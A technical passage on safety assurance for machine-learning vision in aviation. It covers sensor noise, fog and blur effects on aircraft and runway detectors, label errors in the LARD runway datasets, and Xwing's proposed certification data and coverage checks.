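The camera's electronics add read noise, which is present even in complete darkness. If its standard deviation is r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio for a signal of N electrons becomes N / √(N + r²). With r = 5, the ratio barely changes at 10,000 electrons, falls from 10 to 8.9 at 100 electrons, and falls from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 electrons. Read noise matters mainly in dark parts of the image. The EMVA 1288 standard, from the European machine-vision association, defines how to measure a camera's read noise and the fraction of photons it converts to electrons, so engineers can calculate these ratios from a camera's specification.

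A detector needs the aircraft to differ from the sky by more than the noise, and haze reduces that difference. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, use the standard formula:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

In haze, the camera records a brightness I given by I − A = (J − A)·t, where J is the brightness the object would have in clear air and A is the brightness of the haze. The factor t equals e^(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β describes how thick the haze is. If the sky behind an aircraft is about as bright as the haze, the contrast between the aircraft and the sky is multiplied by t, so it shrinks exponentially with distance.

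If visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is 10 kilometres, β is about 0.3 per kilometre. A helicopter 20% darker than the sky then keeps only a tenth of that contrast at 7.6 kilometres, where its body covers one pixel, so the pixel is 2% darker than its surroundings. If the sky produces 10,000 electrons per pixel, the difference is 200 electrons and the noise is 100. In a 12-megapixel image, noise alone would make about 270,000 pixels at least that dark, so no model could reliably pick out the helicopter from this one image.

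Haze can be a problem even when visual flight is legal. Much of European airspace permits visual flight with 5 kilometres of visibility, and in those conditions an aircraft 3 kilometres away has lost about five-sixths of its contrast.

Blur spreads the light from a small object over neighbouring pixels. If the aircraft turns at 10 degrees per second during a 5-millisecond exposure, the image moves by about 3 pixels, and an object one pixel wide loses most of its contrast. Vibration and poor focus also blur the image. A shorter exposure reduces motion blur but collects fewer photons. Too long an exposure saturates pixels, so a pale aircraft near the sun may disappear into a uniform white area.

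Lossy compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which can include a distant aircraft. It can also create a mismatch between training and operation if the network learns from compressed recordings but receives uncompressed images in flight. Dirt on the lens, such as a dead insect, obscures the same part of every image until someone cleans the lens.

Camera misalignment leaves the image sharp but causes errors in position. If a knock turns the camera half a degree in its mount, the network may still detect every aircraft, but the system will place one 3 kilometres away about 26 metres too far to the side.

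### Brightness, contrast and entropy

Cima and colleagues extend the operational design domain beyond outside conditions to include properties of the image itself, which they call image quality metrics. They describe entropy in words but give no formula, so the table uses the usual one.

| Metric | Calculation | Possible meaning of an unusual value |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average over all pixels of V, the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values | Underexposure or overexposure |
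| Contrast | Standard deviation of the pixels' grey values | If low, poor exposure or haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels with each grey value | If low, little texture |

An image whose pixels all have the same grey value has an entropy of 0 bits. The entropy is 1 bit if half the pixels have one value and half another, and 8 bits if 256 values are equally common.

To use a metric as an operating parameter, a team works out how much it will vary in flight and how that variation affects detection. The team then sets an acceptable range and checks that the training and test images cover it in realistic proportions.

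A metric calculated over the whole image can be misleading when the target is small. An image that is half bright sky and half dark forest has high contrast, but a dark helicopter in front of the forest may be almost invisible. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the image into regions and calculating the metrics for each.

All three metrics are also unaffected by how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling an image's pixels at random would leave every value in the table unchanged. The metrics are therefore weak tests for blur, and noise can raise the entropy of an image with little real texture. Cima and colleagues also mention the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which does depend on the arrangement because it counts how often pairs of grey values occur next to each other.

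Software can bring a metric back into range without improving the image. Suppose the sky gives 10,000 electrons per pixel at noon and 100 at dusk. Multiplying the dusk image by 100 restores the noon brightness, but it also raises the noise from 10 to 1,000, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 10. Cima and colleagues warn that a dark image normalised in this way may contain less or different information than one taken at the right brightness. The image is still abnormal, but in a property the team may not be measuring. In the traffic system, pre-processing gives every image the same mean and standard deviation, which would make brightness and contrast look nearly normal, so the software has to calculate both from the original camera data.

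### Ordinary noise, poor conditions and camera faults

A dark image might come from a normal camera at dusk or from a camera with a broken exposure control. The image-quality metrics are the same in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies and belong in different parts of the safety analysis.

| Situation | Examples | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera within its specification, in permitted conditions | Photon noise, read noise, slight blur | Training and testing with realistic noise |
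| Camera within its specification, in poor conditions | Fog, dusk, sun in the lens | Limits on use, with a way to recognise when the aircraft reaches them |
| Camera fault | Frozen image, dead rows of pixels, loose mount | Equipment qualification, built-in tests, maintenance |

Ordinary noise occurs on every flight, so its effect belongs in the model's measured error rate. Test images from the same type of camera already include it. Simulated images are usually too clean, and a team that uses them should add noise with a variance of N + r² at each pixel. Adding the same amount everywhere would make dark areas too noisy or bright areas too clean. If the network has been tested on realistic images, the fault tree should not have a separate entry for ordinary noise, because that would count it twice.

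The effect of poor conditions on the analysis depends on how often they occur and how reliably they are noticed. Cima and colleagues expect an autonomous aircraft to have a higher-level system that responds when poor light or a malfunction degrades traffic detection.

Camera faults are ordinary hardware failures, with rates that engineers can estimate from components in service. Qualification tests show that the equipment works in an aircraft's environment. The traffic system's specification takes its temperatures from DO-160G, the standard for such tests, and requires normal operation from −15 to +55 °C. Built-in tests check for faults during use. A frozen image, for example, can have normal brightness, contrast and entropy, but a frame counter would reveal it. Comparing the horizon in the image with the aircraft's measured attitude could reveal some misalignments.

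Cima and colleagues classify the loss of traffic detection partly by whether anyone receives a warning:

| Loss of traffic detection | Pilot's display | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course |
| Without a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Without a warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

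A built-in test can therefore turn a hazardous failure condition into a minor one without making the camera more reliable. The ratings for the pilot's display are based on the assumption that crews keep looking out as carefully as they would without the system, which may be optimistic because people tend to rely on equipment that usually works.

When noise hides an aircraft in an otherwise normal image, a built-in test gives the crew no warning because the camera has no fault. False detections are also dangerous. Cima and colleagues classify misleading traffic information on an autonomous aircraft as catastrophic because it could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

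### Detectors in noise, fog and darkness

Researchers often measure these effects by corrupting clean images with software and retesting the detector. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this with a small runway detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

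The detector made an error on 20.2% of the clean images. With five types of corruption, the percentages were:

| Corruption | Light | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 60.0 | 81.6 |
| Poor focus | 24.6 | 42.1 | 61.6 |
| Increased brightness | 28.1 | 45.1 | 60.5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Fog | 24.2 | 26.1 | 29.3 |

The table shows that the detector is sensitive to each corruption, but it can't be used to rank the dangers in flight, because the levels are settings of a general-purpose image filter and don't correspond to a particular camera or visibility. Fog appears fairly harmless here, but "severe" fog may be mild by aviation standards, and "severe" noise may be much worse than any working camera produces. Results for one condition may also be a poor guide to another. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people from the air, includes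 three detectors that lose at most 11% of their recall (the share of people they find) in rain and all of it in low light.

Dario and colleagues also tested a filter based on image metrics, which rejected any image whose brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content fell outside the usual range in the training images. Under light Gaussian noise, the filter rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected only about 16% of the images that caused errors. The metrics measured how unusual an image was, which was a poor predictor of whether the detector would get it wrong. Acceptable ranges need to be based on tests of the detector as well as on the training images.

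Real low-light images are harder to obtain. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 200 real night images from eight airports and 200 daytime images from the same airports for comparison. They scored detectors by average precision, which combines how many runways a detector finds, how many of its boxes are correct and how accurately it places them. A perfect score is 100.

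| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and simulated together, best method | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The test images were the same each time, so the higher night scores came entirely from training. Much of the original loss in performance was therefore due to model uncertainty, even though darkness looks like a sensor problem. The remaining gap between day and night may be partly due to lost information, but a runway also looks different at night, when it is outlined by lights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of camera noise.

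Pouladi and colleagues found a similar pattern with small drones in artificial fog. Detectors trained only on clear images mostly missed the drones and produced relatively few false alarms. In one video, the smallest detector's tracking score fell from a perfect 1.0 in clear air to 0.27 in moderate fog and 0 in the thickest fog. When half of its training images contained fog, it scored 0.99 in moderate fog and 0.57 in the thickest. Using software to remove the haze before detection raised the original detector's scores to 0.99 and 0.28. The images in moderate fog evidently still contained enough information, but the detector had not been trained to use it. In the thickest fog, neither method fully made up for the loss.

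These recoveries are probably better than real fog would allow. The fog formula multiplies the whole clear image by t, including the camera's noise. In real fog, the contrast shrinks before the light reaches the sensor, and the camera then adds its noise at full strength. Unless a team adds noise after the artificial fog, its images will be cleaner than real ones and easier to restore.

Detection performance can also drop suddenly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested detection on videos of drones filmed from the ground, with ten levels of artificial fog added. Average precision fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the drop occurred in light to moderate fog. Training with fog improved the results at every fog level but lowered the score in clear air by 9.1%,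 and it didn't prevent a large drop in the thickest fog. The artificial fog is densest in the middle of the image, where most of the drones are, so the exact figures may not apply to real weather. If real fog causes a similarly steep drop, a traffic detector's visibility limit needs a generous margin, because a small error in the reported visibility could mean that the detector misses most aircraft.

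## Runway image datasets: errors in the labels

A detector's error rate is measured by comparing its outputs with labels, which also contain errors. Runway images are useful for studying label errors because one open dataset has a detailed description of how its labels are produced.

That dataset is LARD, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published it because they knew of no open collection of runway images taken from the front, as a camera in a landing aircraft would take them. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, which turns satellite imagery into views from any chosen point. The test set has about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Each label gives the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners. Other groups have since used LARD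 to test their own detectors, some of which have statistical guarantees.

### Projecting the corners

For a synthetic image, a program calculates the label from the latitude, longitude and altitude of each corner and the position and orientation of the virtual camera. It first works out where the corner lies relative to the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. A model of the camera then converts these distances into pixels:

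u = u₀ + f·X/Z and v = v₀ + f·Y/Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. An image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887. A corner 20 metres to the right and 1,000 metres ahead therefore appears 887 × 20/1,000 ≈ 18 pixels to the right of the centre.

Someone enters the corners of each runway once, and the program then labels every image of that runway. Labelling therefore takes very little work, but any mistake in the corners is copied into every label. LARD's training set has about 450 images per runway, so if a corner is 3 metres too far left in the database, about 450 labels are wrong in the same direction. With the camera above, a 3-metre error spans 0.4 pixels when the aircraft is 6,000 metres away and 9.5 pixels at 280 metres. Errors close to the runway matter most, because a position calculated from image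 points becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitude (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*).

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, made label accuracy one of four quality requirements for LARD and concluded that automatic projection "directly satisfies" it. The projection is exact, but the label is only as accurate as the coordinates used. They will match the picture if they were read from the same satellite imagery, but may not if they came from another source.

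### Corners that don't fit the picture

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the dataset, which has about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. The team started with an open database of runway corners and found that its coordinates were usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite image was misaligned.

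Coordinates that fit one image source often didn't fit another, so correcting the database once would not have been enough. The suppliers lay their satellite images over the terrain differently and use different ground heights, and the simulators simplify the geometry. The label on a synthetic image has to match the runway as it appears there, even if that puts it in the wrong place on Earth. Bougacha and colleagues considered an offset of a few metres at a corner enough to make a label unusable.

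Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the corners again in each source. They placed a virtual camera directly above each end of a runway, looking down, and discarded images with missing markings. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images then drew a box around the "piano", the block of white stripes at the threshold. They used the two lower corners of the box as the corners of the runway, and a program projected those corners back onto the ground to get their coordinates. They give no figure for the error that remains.

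They also had to decide which runways to label, because many airports in the dataset have several. A runway counts as inside the operational design domain if the aircraft is within that runway's approach cone, the range of positions and angles for a normal landing. If the aircraft is just outside the cone, the runway goes into an extended category. To see how much this rule matters, Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with the same settings but different labels, and scored each in three ways. The table gives average precision out of 100.

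| Runways labelled in training | Scored on runways inside the limits | Scored on both categories | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the limits only | 69.7 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| Both categories | 62.7 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

The second detector finds about 95% of the runways in the extended category, and the first finds about 56%. If the test labels omit those runways, correct detections of them count as false alarms, which is why the second detector scores only 62.7 in the first column. Flexible scoring accepts whichever extended runways give the detector its best score, and the two detectors then score almost the same. A change in the labelling rule can therefore move a score by several points even if every labelled corner is in the right place.

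### Labels for real flights

The videos in LARD come without data about the camera or the aircraft's position, so Ducoffe and colleagues marked the runway corners by hand. This works for any image, but it leaves no independent data to check the marks against.

People labelling an image can locate a point on the runway more accurately from side to side than along its length. With the camera described above, 1,000 metres from the threshold and 67 metres above the runway, a mark one pixel too far to the side is about 1.1 metres off on the ground. A mark one pixel too high puts the threshold about 17 metres too far away, because the camera views the runway at a shallow angle.

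Small targets are even harder to label accurately. For *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021), people marked the centre of a distant aircraft in some frames and a program filled in the rest by linear interpolation. The paper calls these labels "indicative only", because haze and poor contrast make the centre a matter of judgement, and recommends using them to check that a detector has found the right part of the image. Interpolation adds more error when the target doesn't move at a constant velocity across the image. If it accelerates at 8 pixels per second squared and the marks are 2 seconds apart, the interpolated position is up to 4 pixels off.

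Projection can also label runways in real images if the aircraft records its position and attitude, the runway corners have been surveyed and the camera is calibrated. *TartanAviation* (2024) applies the same idea to fixed cameras that film passing aircraft. It interpolates the positions that the aircraft broadcast by radio to match the 24 video frames per second, projects them into the images and corrects the resulting labels frame by frame.

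This method depends on synchronized clocks. At 70 metres per second, an offset of 50 milliseconds between the camera clock and the navigation clock misplaces the aircraft by 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 metres. The offset always places the aircraft too far forward or always too far back, depending on which clock is ahead, so collecting more approaches doesn't average the error out.

The same offset pairs the image with the wrong attitude. If the aircraft's nose swings at 2 degrees per second, it moves 0.1 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which shifts the projected runway by about 1.5 pixels at any distance. At 6,000 metres, a runway 45 metres wide covers fewer than 7 pixels, so the label would be off by almost a quarter of the runway's width.

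The error budget below compares these contributions to the ground-truth error in a corner's sideways position, in pixels. The values for the individual errors are plausible but invented.

| Source of error | Assumed size | At 6,000 m | At 1,000 m | At 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the runway corner | 0.1 m | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Aircraft position | 0.5 m | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Aircraft attitude | 0.05° | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
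| Clock offset while the nose swings at 2° per second | 50 ms | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Lens calibration | 0.3 pixels | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined | | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The combined value is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is correct if the errors are independent. Here the clock offset is the largest source of error at long range. Reducing it to 5 milliseconds would roughly halve the total at 6,000 and 1,000 metres, but only lower it to 1.8 pixels at 280 metres, where error in the aircraft's position matters more. Any constant error, such as one from a camera mounted at a slight angle, needs a separate entry because it doesn't average out.

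### What wrong labels do to a test

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a runway, let e be the model's true error rate and r the share of wrong labels. The test counts an error whenever the model and the label disagree, which happens if exactly one of them is wrong. If label errors are independent of model errors,

observed error = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = e + r(1 − 2e)

If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model that is wrong on one image in a thousand has an observed error rate of 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.998 ≈ 0.011. Almost all of these apparent errors are label errors. A model with twice the true error rate would have an observed error rate of about 0.012. On 10,000 test images, the second model would disagree with the labels about 120 times and the first about 110 times, but either count would vary by about 10 by chance.

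A team could correct for this by solving the formula for e, but it would need to know r very precisely. In the example, a team that believed r was 0.8% would calculate a true error rate of 0.003, three times too high. If it believed r was 1.2%, it would calculate a negative error rate. To verify an error rate of one in 100,000 images directly, a team would need labels that are wrong less often than that.

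Published labels can be much less accurate. The LARD papers don't report an error rate for their labels, and the best-known figures are for general-purpose datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used software to find suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets and had people check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting or removing these labels did not change the ranking of the models. The formula also preserves the ranking when label errors are independent, because the observed error rises with e as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between models but not for a safety analysis, which requires the error rate itself.

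If the model's and the labels' position errors are independent, their variances add. When the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the labels' has 2, the measured standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 pixels. With a label error of a third of a pixel, it would be 1.05 pixels, which is close enough to 1 for most purposes. By that standard, even the better clock in the budget above would leave the labels too inaccurate to test a model with a 1-pixel error.

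### Errors shared by labels and model

Independent label errors make a model look worse than it is. This may lead a team to reject a good model, but it won't make a bad one look safe. Shared errors can. If c is the share of images on which the model and the label are wrong together, the formula for a yes-or-no question becomes

observed error = e + r − 2c

If the model and the labels are wrong on the same 1% of images, then e, r and c are all 0.01 and the observed error is zero. This could happen if the annotators overlooked very distant runways in both the training and the test images. The model would learn to miss them too, and each miss in the test would match the label and count as correct.

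Position labels can also contain a consistent error that testing does not reveal. In LARD 2.0, the corner coordinates for each image source depend on a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images. If the people labelling those images had always placed the corners 1 metre inside the runway edges, the detector would have learned the same offset, and the labels on every synthetic image would show a 45-metre-wide runway as 43 metres wide. A landing network trained and tested on these labels would appear to have no bias.

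In flight, this would have the same effect as a runway database that overstates the runway's width. Distance and altitude estimates would both be 45/43 of their true values, or almost 5% too high. The system would report 3,000 metres as 3,140, and the aircraft would be lower than reported. Nothing suggests that the LARD 2.0 labels have this bias, but a test on the dataset alone couldn't rule it out.

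### Training and testing

Label errors in the training set change the model itself, while those in the test set only change what a team believes about it.

Random errors in training labels partly cancel out if they are independent. If a hundred similar images have labels with independent errors of 2 pixels, the average label is off by only about 0.2 pixels, and a network trained to minimise squared error learns something close to that average. LARD's 14,433 training images use the corners of only 32 runways, so images of the same runway share its survey errors, and these average out over only 32 runways. A high-capacity network can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them.

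The choice of loss affects how much harm a badly wrong label does. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) analyses the loss that a popular family of detectors uses to learn the positions of points such as runway corners. With squared error, the influence of a label on training grows in proportion to its distance d from the model's answer. With this other loss, it is proportional to

d · exp(−d² / 2s²)

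where s depends on the size of the object and the expected label noise. If s is 2 pixels, a label 2 pixels away has an influence of 1.2, and a label 10 pixels away has almost none (about 0.00004). A grossly wrong label therefore does little damage. But if the label is right and the model is 10 pixels off, training hardly corrects the model either, so large errors can persist.

| Label errors | Effect on the model | Effect on the test result |
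|---|---|---|
| Random, in training labels | Slightly worse, less so with more independent labels | The test shows the loss of accuracy |
| Random, in test labels | None | The error looks too large |
| Constant bias, in training labels only | Biased | The test shows the bias |
| Constant bias, in test labels only | None | The test shows a bias that the model doesn't have |
| The same bias in both | Biased | The test doesn't show the bias |

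### Finding and limiting label errors

Double annotation, in which two people label the same image without seeing each other's work, gives a direct estimate of random error. The difference between their marks has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single annotator's error, so a typical difference of 2.8 pixels means each annotator is typically off by about 2 pixels. Averaging their marks reduces this error to about 1.4 pixels. For yes-or-no labels, two annotators who are each wrong on 1% of images will disagree on about 2% of them, and a third person can settle those. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one image in 10,000, but two people who follow the same misleading instruction or look at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake.

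Annotating a large dataset twice is expensive, so a team needs a way to choose which labels to check first. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes how to use a model to find suspicious labels. The team divides the data into parts and, for each part, trains the model on the others and records its probabilities for the images left out. The team then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the model's average probability for that category over the images that carry its label. If the threshold for "runway" is 0.92 and the model gives an image labelled "no runway" a 0.97 probability of a runway, the team marks that label as a possible error. Counting these images for every pair of categories gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse one with the other. The team can correct or remove the suspicious labels before it trains the model again.

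The method finds disagreements between a model and its labels, so it misses any labelling mistake that the model has learned to repeat. It can also flag the wrong images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method identified did not match those that people recognised. A person should therefore check the flagged images before deleting them, particularly in a test set. Automatically removing every image on which the model and the label disagree would also remove the model's real errors and inflate the test result.

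Software that produces labels needs checking too. *ALINA* (2024) describes an algorithm that marked the painted lines in 60,249 taxiway images. Its developers evaluated it against a separate reference set they made by hand.

Detecting shared bias in the labels requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the labelling process. For the drone-racing dataset *Race Against the Machine* (2023), a detector proposed the positions of the gate corners, people reviewed all of them, and a motion-capture system separately recorded the drone's position. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, recommend a similar separation for runways. They define the visual error as the difference between the detected runway features and a projection from the independently known aircraft position and runway geometry. They criticise LARD and similar datasets for lacking an independent reference for each moment of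 an approach. Their simulator produces the images and the ground truth from the same trajectory file, which eliminates clock offsets. It can therefore isolate a model's errors very well, but a team would still have to measure the offset on a real aircraft.

The independent measurement can be imprecise and still be good enough to detect a labelling bias. Daedalean's flight tests in Florida used GPS with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres as the reference. At 280 metres from the runway, that corresponds to more than 30 pixels, which is too coarse for checking individual corner labels. But the 1-metre labelling bias described above would make the system's distance estimate 140 metres too long at a range of 3,000 metres, an error large enough to detect with this GPS reference on the first approach.

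## Xwing's vision-based landing: data quality and coverage

The data behind a safety argument must be complete and representative as well as correctly labelled. Complete data include every condition in the operational design domain, so a dataset with no night images is incomplete if the aircraft flies at night. Representative data contain those conditions in realistic proportions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how Xwing, a San Francisco company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, proposed to show the FAA that its data met both requirements. At the time, Xwing's own airline flew 35 Cessna Caravans on more than 400 flights a week.

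Xwing's landing system uses camera images to supplement GPS and the radio beams of an instrument landing system. A neural network finds the runway and outputs the positions of its corners, with an uncertainty for each. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position, tracks the corners from frame to frame and checks the results for consistency.

### The allowed failure rate

Durand and colleagues give a notional hazard table, which includes these rows:

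| Function | Failure | Severity | Allowed probability per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Erroneous pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide location | Erroneous latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect runway | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ |

The detector may therefore miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. The FAA's usual ceiling for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and Durand and colleagues do not explain why their limit is looser. A missed runway is fairly tolerable in this design because GPS and the radio beams still provide guidance. The table has no row for a runway detected in the wrong place. If the consistency checks don't catch that error, it could lead to an erroneous location, which is hazardous.

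Durand and colleagues treat the model as a black box and judge it only by its outputs. They do so because network designs are numerous and change quickly, formal proof methods work only for small networks, and allowing only interpretable models would limit performance. They compare this approach to qualifying hardware, and argue that certification needs full traceability only for the finished model and the data used to test it.

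This approach works for any network, but it depends almost entirely on the test data. A detector that relied on an irrelevant feature of the surroundings would pass if that feature appeared in every test image. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that EASA considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

### Separate data for certification

Xwing's test set, which it calls the certification set, contains only real images. No landing sequence has images in both this set and the training set.

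| Dataset | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic | – | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Certification, real | 9 | 3,488 |

Under the proposed policy, a separate certification team controls every data collection campaign. It reserves some of the new images and releases the rest to the developers. When a model is ready, the team runs it on the reserved images and reports the results. If the model fails, the team may describe the general type of failure, such as missed runways at long range, but may not hand over the images. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) recommends the same separation.

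Xwing deliberately trains on every runway where it expects to fly, including alternates, and these runways account for 80% of the development data. Durand and colleagues call this practice "healthy" overfitting. It sensibly avoids unfamiliar runways, which caused much larger errors in Daedalean's landing system, but it also means the certification set mainly measures performance on new approaches to known runways. Its results would not apply if the airline added an airport, and might not apply if an airport rebuilt or repainted a runway.

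Version control makes the data traceable. Software calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each image and its labels, and the hash changes if anyone edits or corrupts them. Xwing also records when and where each image was taken and the aircraft's attitude, and logs every correction or deletion. An auditor can then check that no certification image was in the training set and recreate the data behind an earlier model. A hash can't show that a label was right, and comparing hashes finds only exact copies. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart have different hashes, so Xwing also has to separate the data by landing sequence.

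### Checking coverage

Xwing first describes the operational design domain as a list of parameters, each with the expected frequency of its values. The published example has only two. The glide slope angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at 1 and 7 degrees. The distance to the runway is between 0 and 4 nautical miles, with short distances the most likely. A fuller description would add roll angle, location, time of day and weather.

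The team can then compare the data with these frequencies, one parameter at a time. EASA's guidance suggests statistical tests such as chi-squared, which divides a parameter's range into bins and adds up the differences between observed and expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found this test unusable on 1.97 million rows of simulated data, because a sample that large fails over even trivial differences. For example, suppose 20% of the samples should be night flights but 20.5% are. This mismatch gives a χ² of 0.16 with 1,000 samples, far below the usual rejection limit of 3.84, but about 308 with 1.97 million.

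Stefani and colleagues therefore used measures that do not grow with the number of samples. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P·ln(P/Q), where P is the expected share of samples in a bin and Q is the observed share. It is zero for a perfect match, and they count 0.5 or more as a failure. In their data, the values for the relative altitude of two aircraft were nearly complete, filling almost 90% of the bins, but were not representative. Their divergence was 1.04 because most values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution was much wider.

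But that distribution was an engineering assumption, so the target could be wrong instead of the data. Their other measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good" at 0.17. This is hard to reconcile with their description, because by their formula a V of 0.17 means moving about 8% of the samples to other bins would be enough to produce a perfect match.

Checking parameters separately also misses combinations. A dataset can have the right shares of night and rain images but no images of rain at night. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA therefore expects in its guidance that tests cover all pairs of parameters. With eight parameters of ten bins each, there are 28 pairs of parameters and 2,800 pairs of bins, compared with 100 million combinations of all eight. Xwing's certification set would be far too small to cover even the pairs. Weather and time of day barely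 change during one approach, so if each of the nine flights made one approach, they cover at most about nine combinations of the two.

Durand and colleagues also propose two indicators, R² and S², from an internal FAA document by Trung Pham. R² measures how well a model fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the correct answers from their mean)

A value of 1 means a perfect fit to the data used in the calculation. S² indicates whether the training data adequately cover the model's operating range. So far it applies only to a single neuron without an activation function, which is a straight line when there is one input.

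The standard formula for a straight line shows why an indicator of fit is not enough. If n training points have inputs xᵢ with mean x̄, and the noise has variance σ², then the variance of the fitted line at input x is

σ² · [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

If a team fits a line to 100 images taken at distances spread evenly between 1 and 2 nautical miles, the line's standard deviation is 0.1σ at 1.5 miles and 0.87σ at 4 miles. If the images were instead spread evenly from 0 to 4 miles, it would be 0.2σ at 4 miles. R² can be close to 1 in both cases. Deep networks have no comparably simple formula, so S² is not yet a usable check for Xwing's detector.

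The last proposed check, the distribution discriminator from the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, evaluates whether a dataset is complete. A common way to build one is to train a second model to distinguish the dataset's images from images recorded in normal operation. If this model does no better than guessing on new images, the two sets look alike. If it does better, engineers can examine the images it classifies most confidently and look for the reason. The check can reveal differences that nobody thought to list as parameters, such as a dirty lens, but it can also pick up harmless ones, such as a different image compression setting.

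A discriminator is poor at finding rare conditions. Suppose 1% of operational images show snow, the test set has none, and the two sets are otherwise alike. Given equal numbers of images from both sets, even a perfect discriminator would be right only 50.5% of the time. On 2,000 images, chance alone moves the result by about 1.1 percentage points, so the team would probably not notice that snow was missing. If the detector always failed in snow, it would fail on 1% of operational images.

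| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | Missing or rare values | Missing combinations, unlisted conditions |
| Pairs of parameters | Missing pairs | Missing combinations of three or more, unlisted conditions |
| R² | Poor fit to the available data | Conditions absent from the data |
| S² | Gaps in the training range of a linear model | Gaps that affect a deep network |
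| Distribution discriminator | Differences from operational images, including unlisted ones | Rare conditions, and any that are also absent from the operational images |

After testing a range of methods for EASA, the MLEAP Consortium similarly concluded that no single method was sufficient and that all required expert interpretation. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, including the system's technical requirements and the development process, but none of the methods could isolate the effect of even a few of them. The consortium tried the methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks, which included detecting aircraft damage in photographs and avoiding collisions between drones. The methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech recordings.

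The recommended process uses the operational design domain to determine which data to collect, then uses the trained model's errors to identify where more are needed. The second step matters because a dataset can match the expected frequency of every condition and still have too few examples of one on which the model performs poorly. Pham (2025) warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that oversampling part of the domain can shift the model or bias an analysis. A team can train on extra night images, for example, but it has to correct for them when it estimates a failure rate.

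### Searching for failures in simulation

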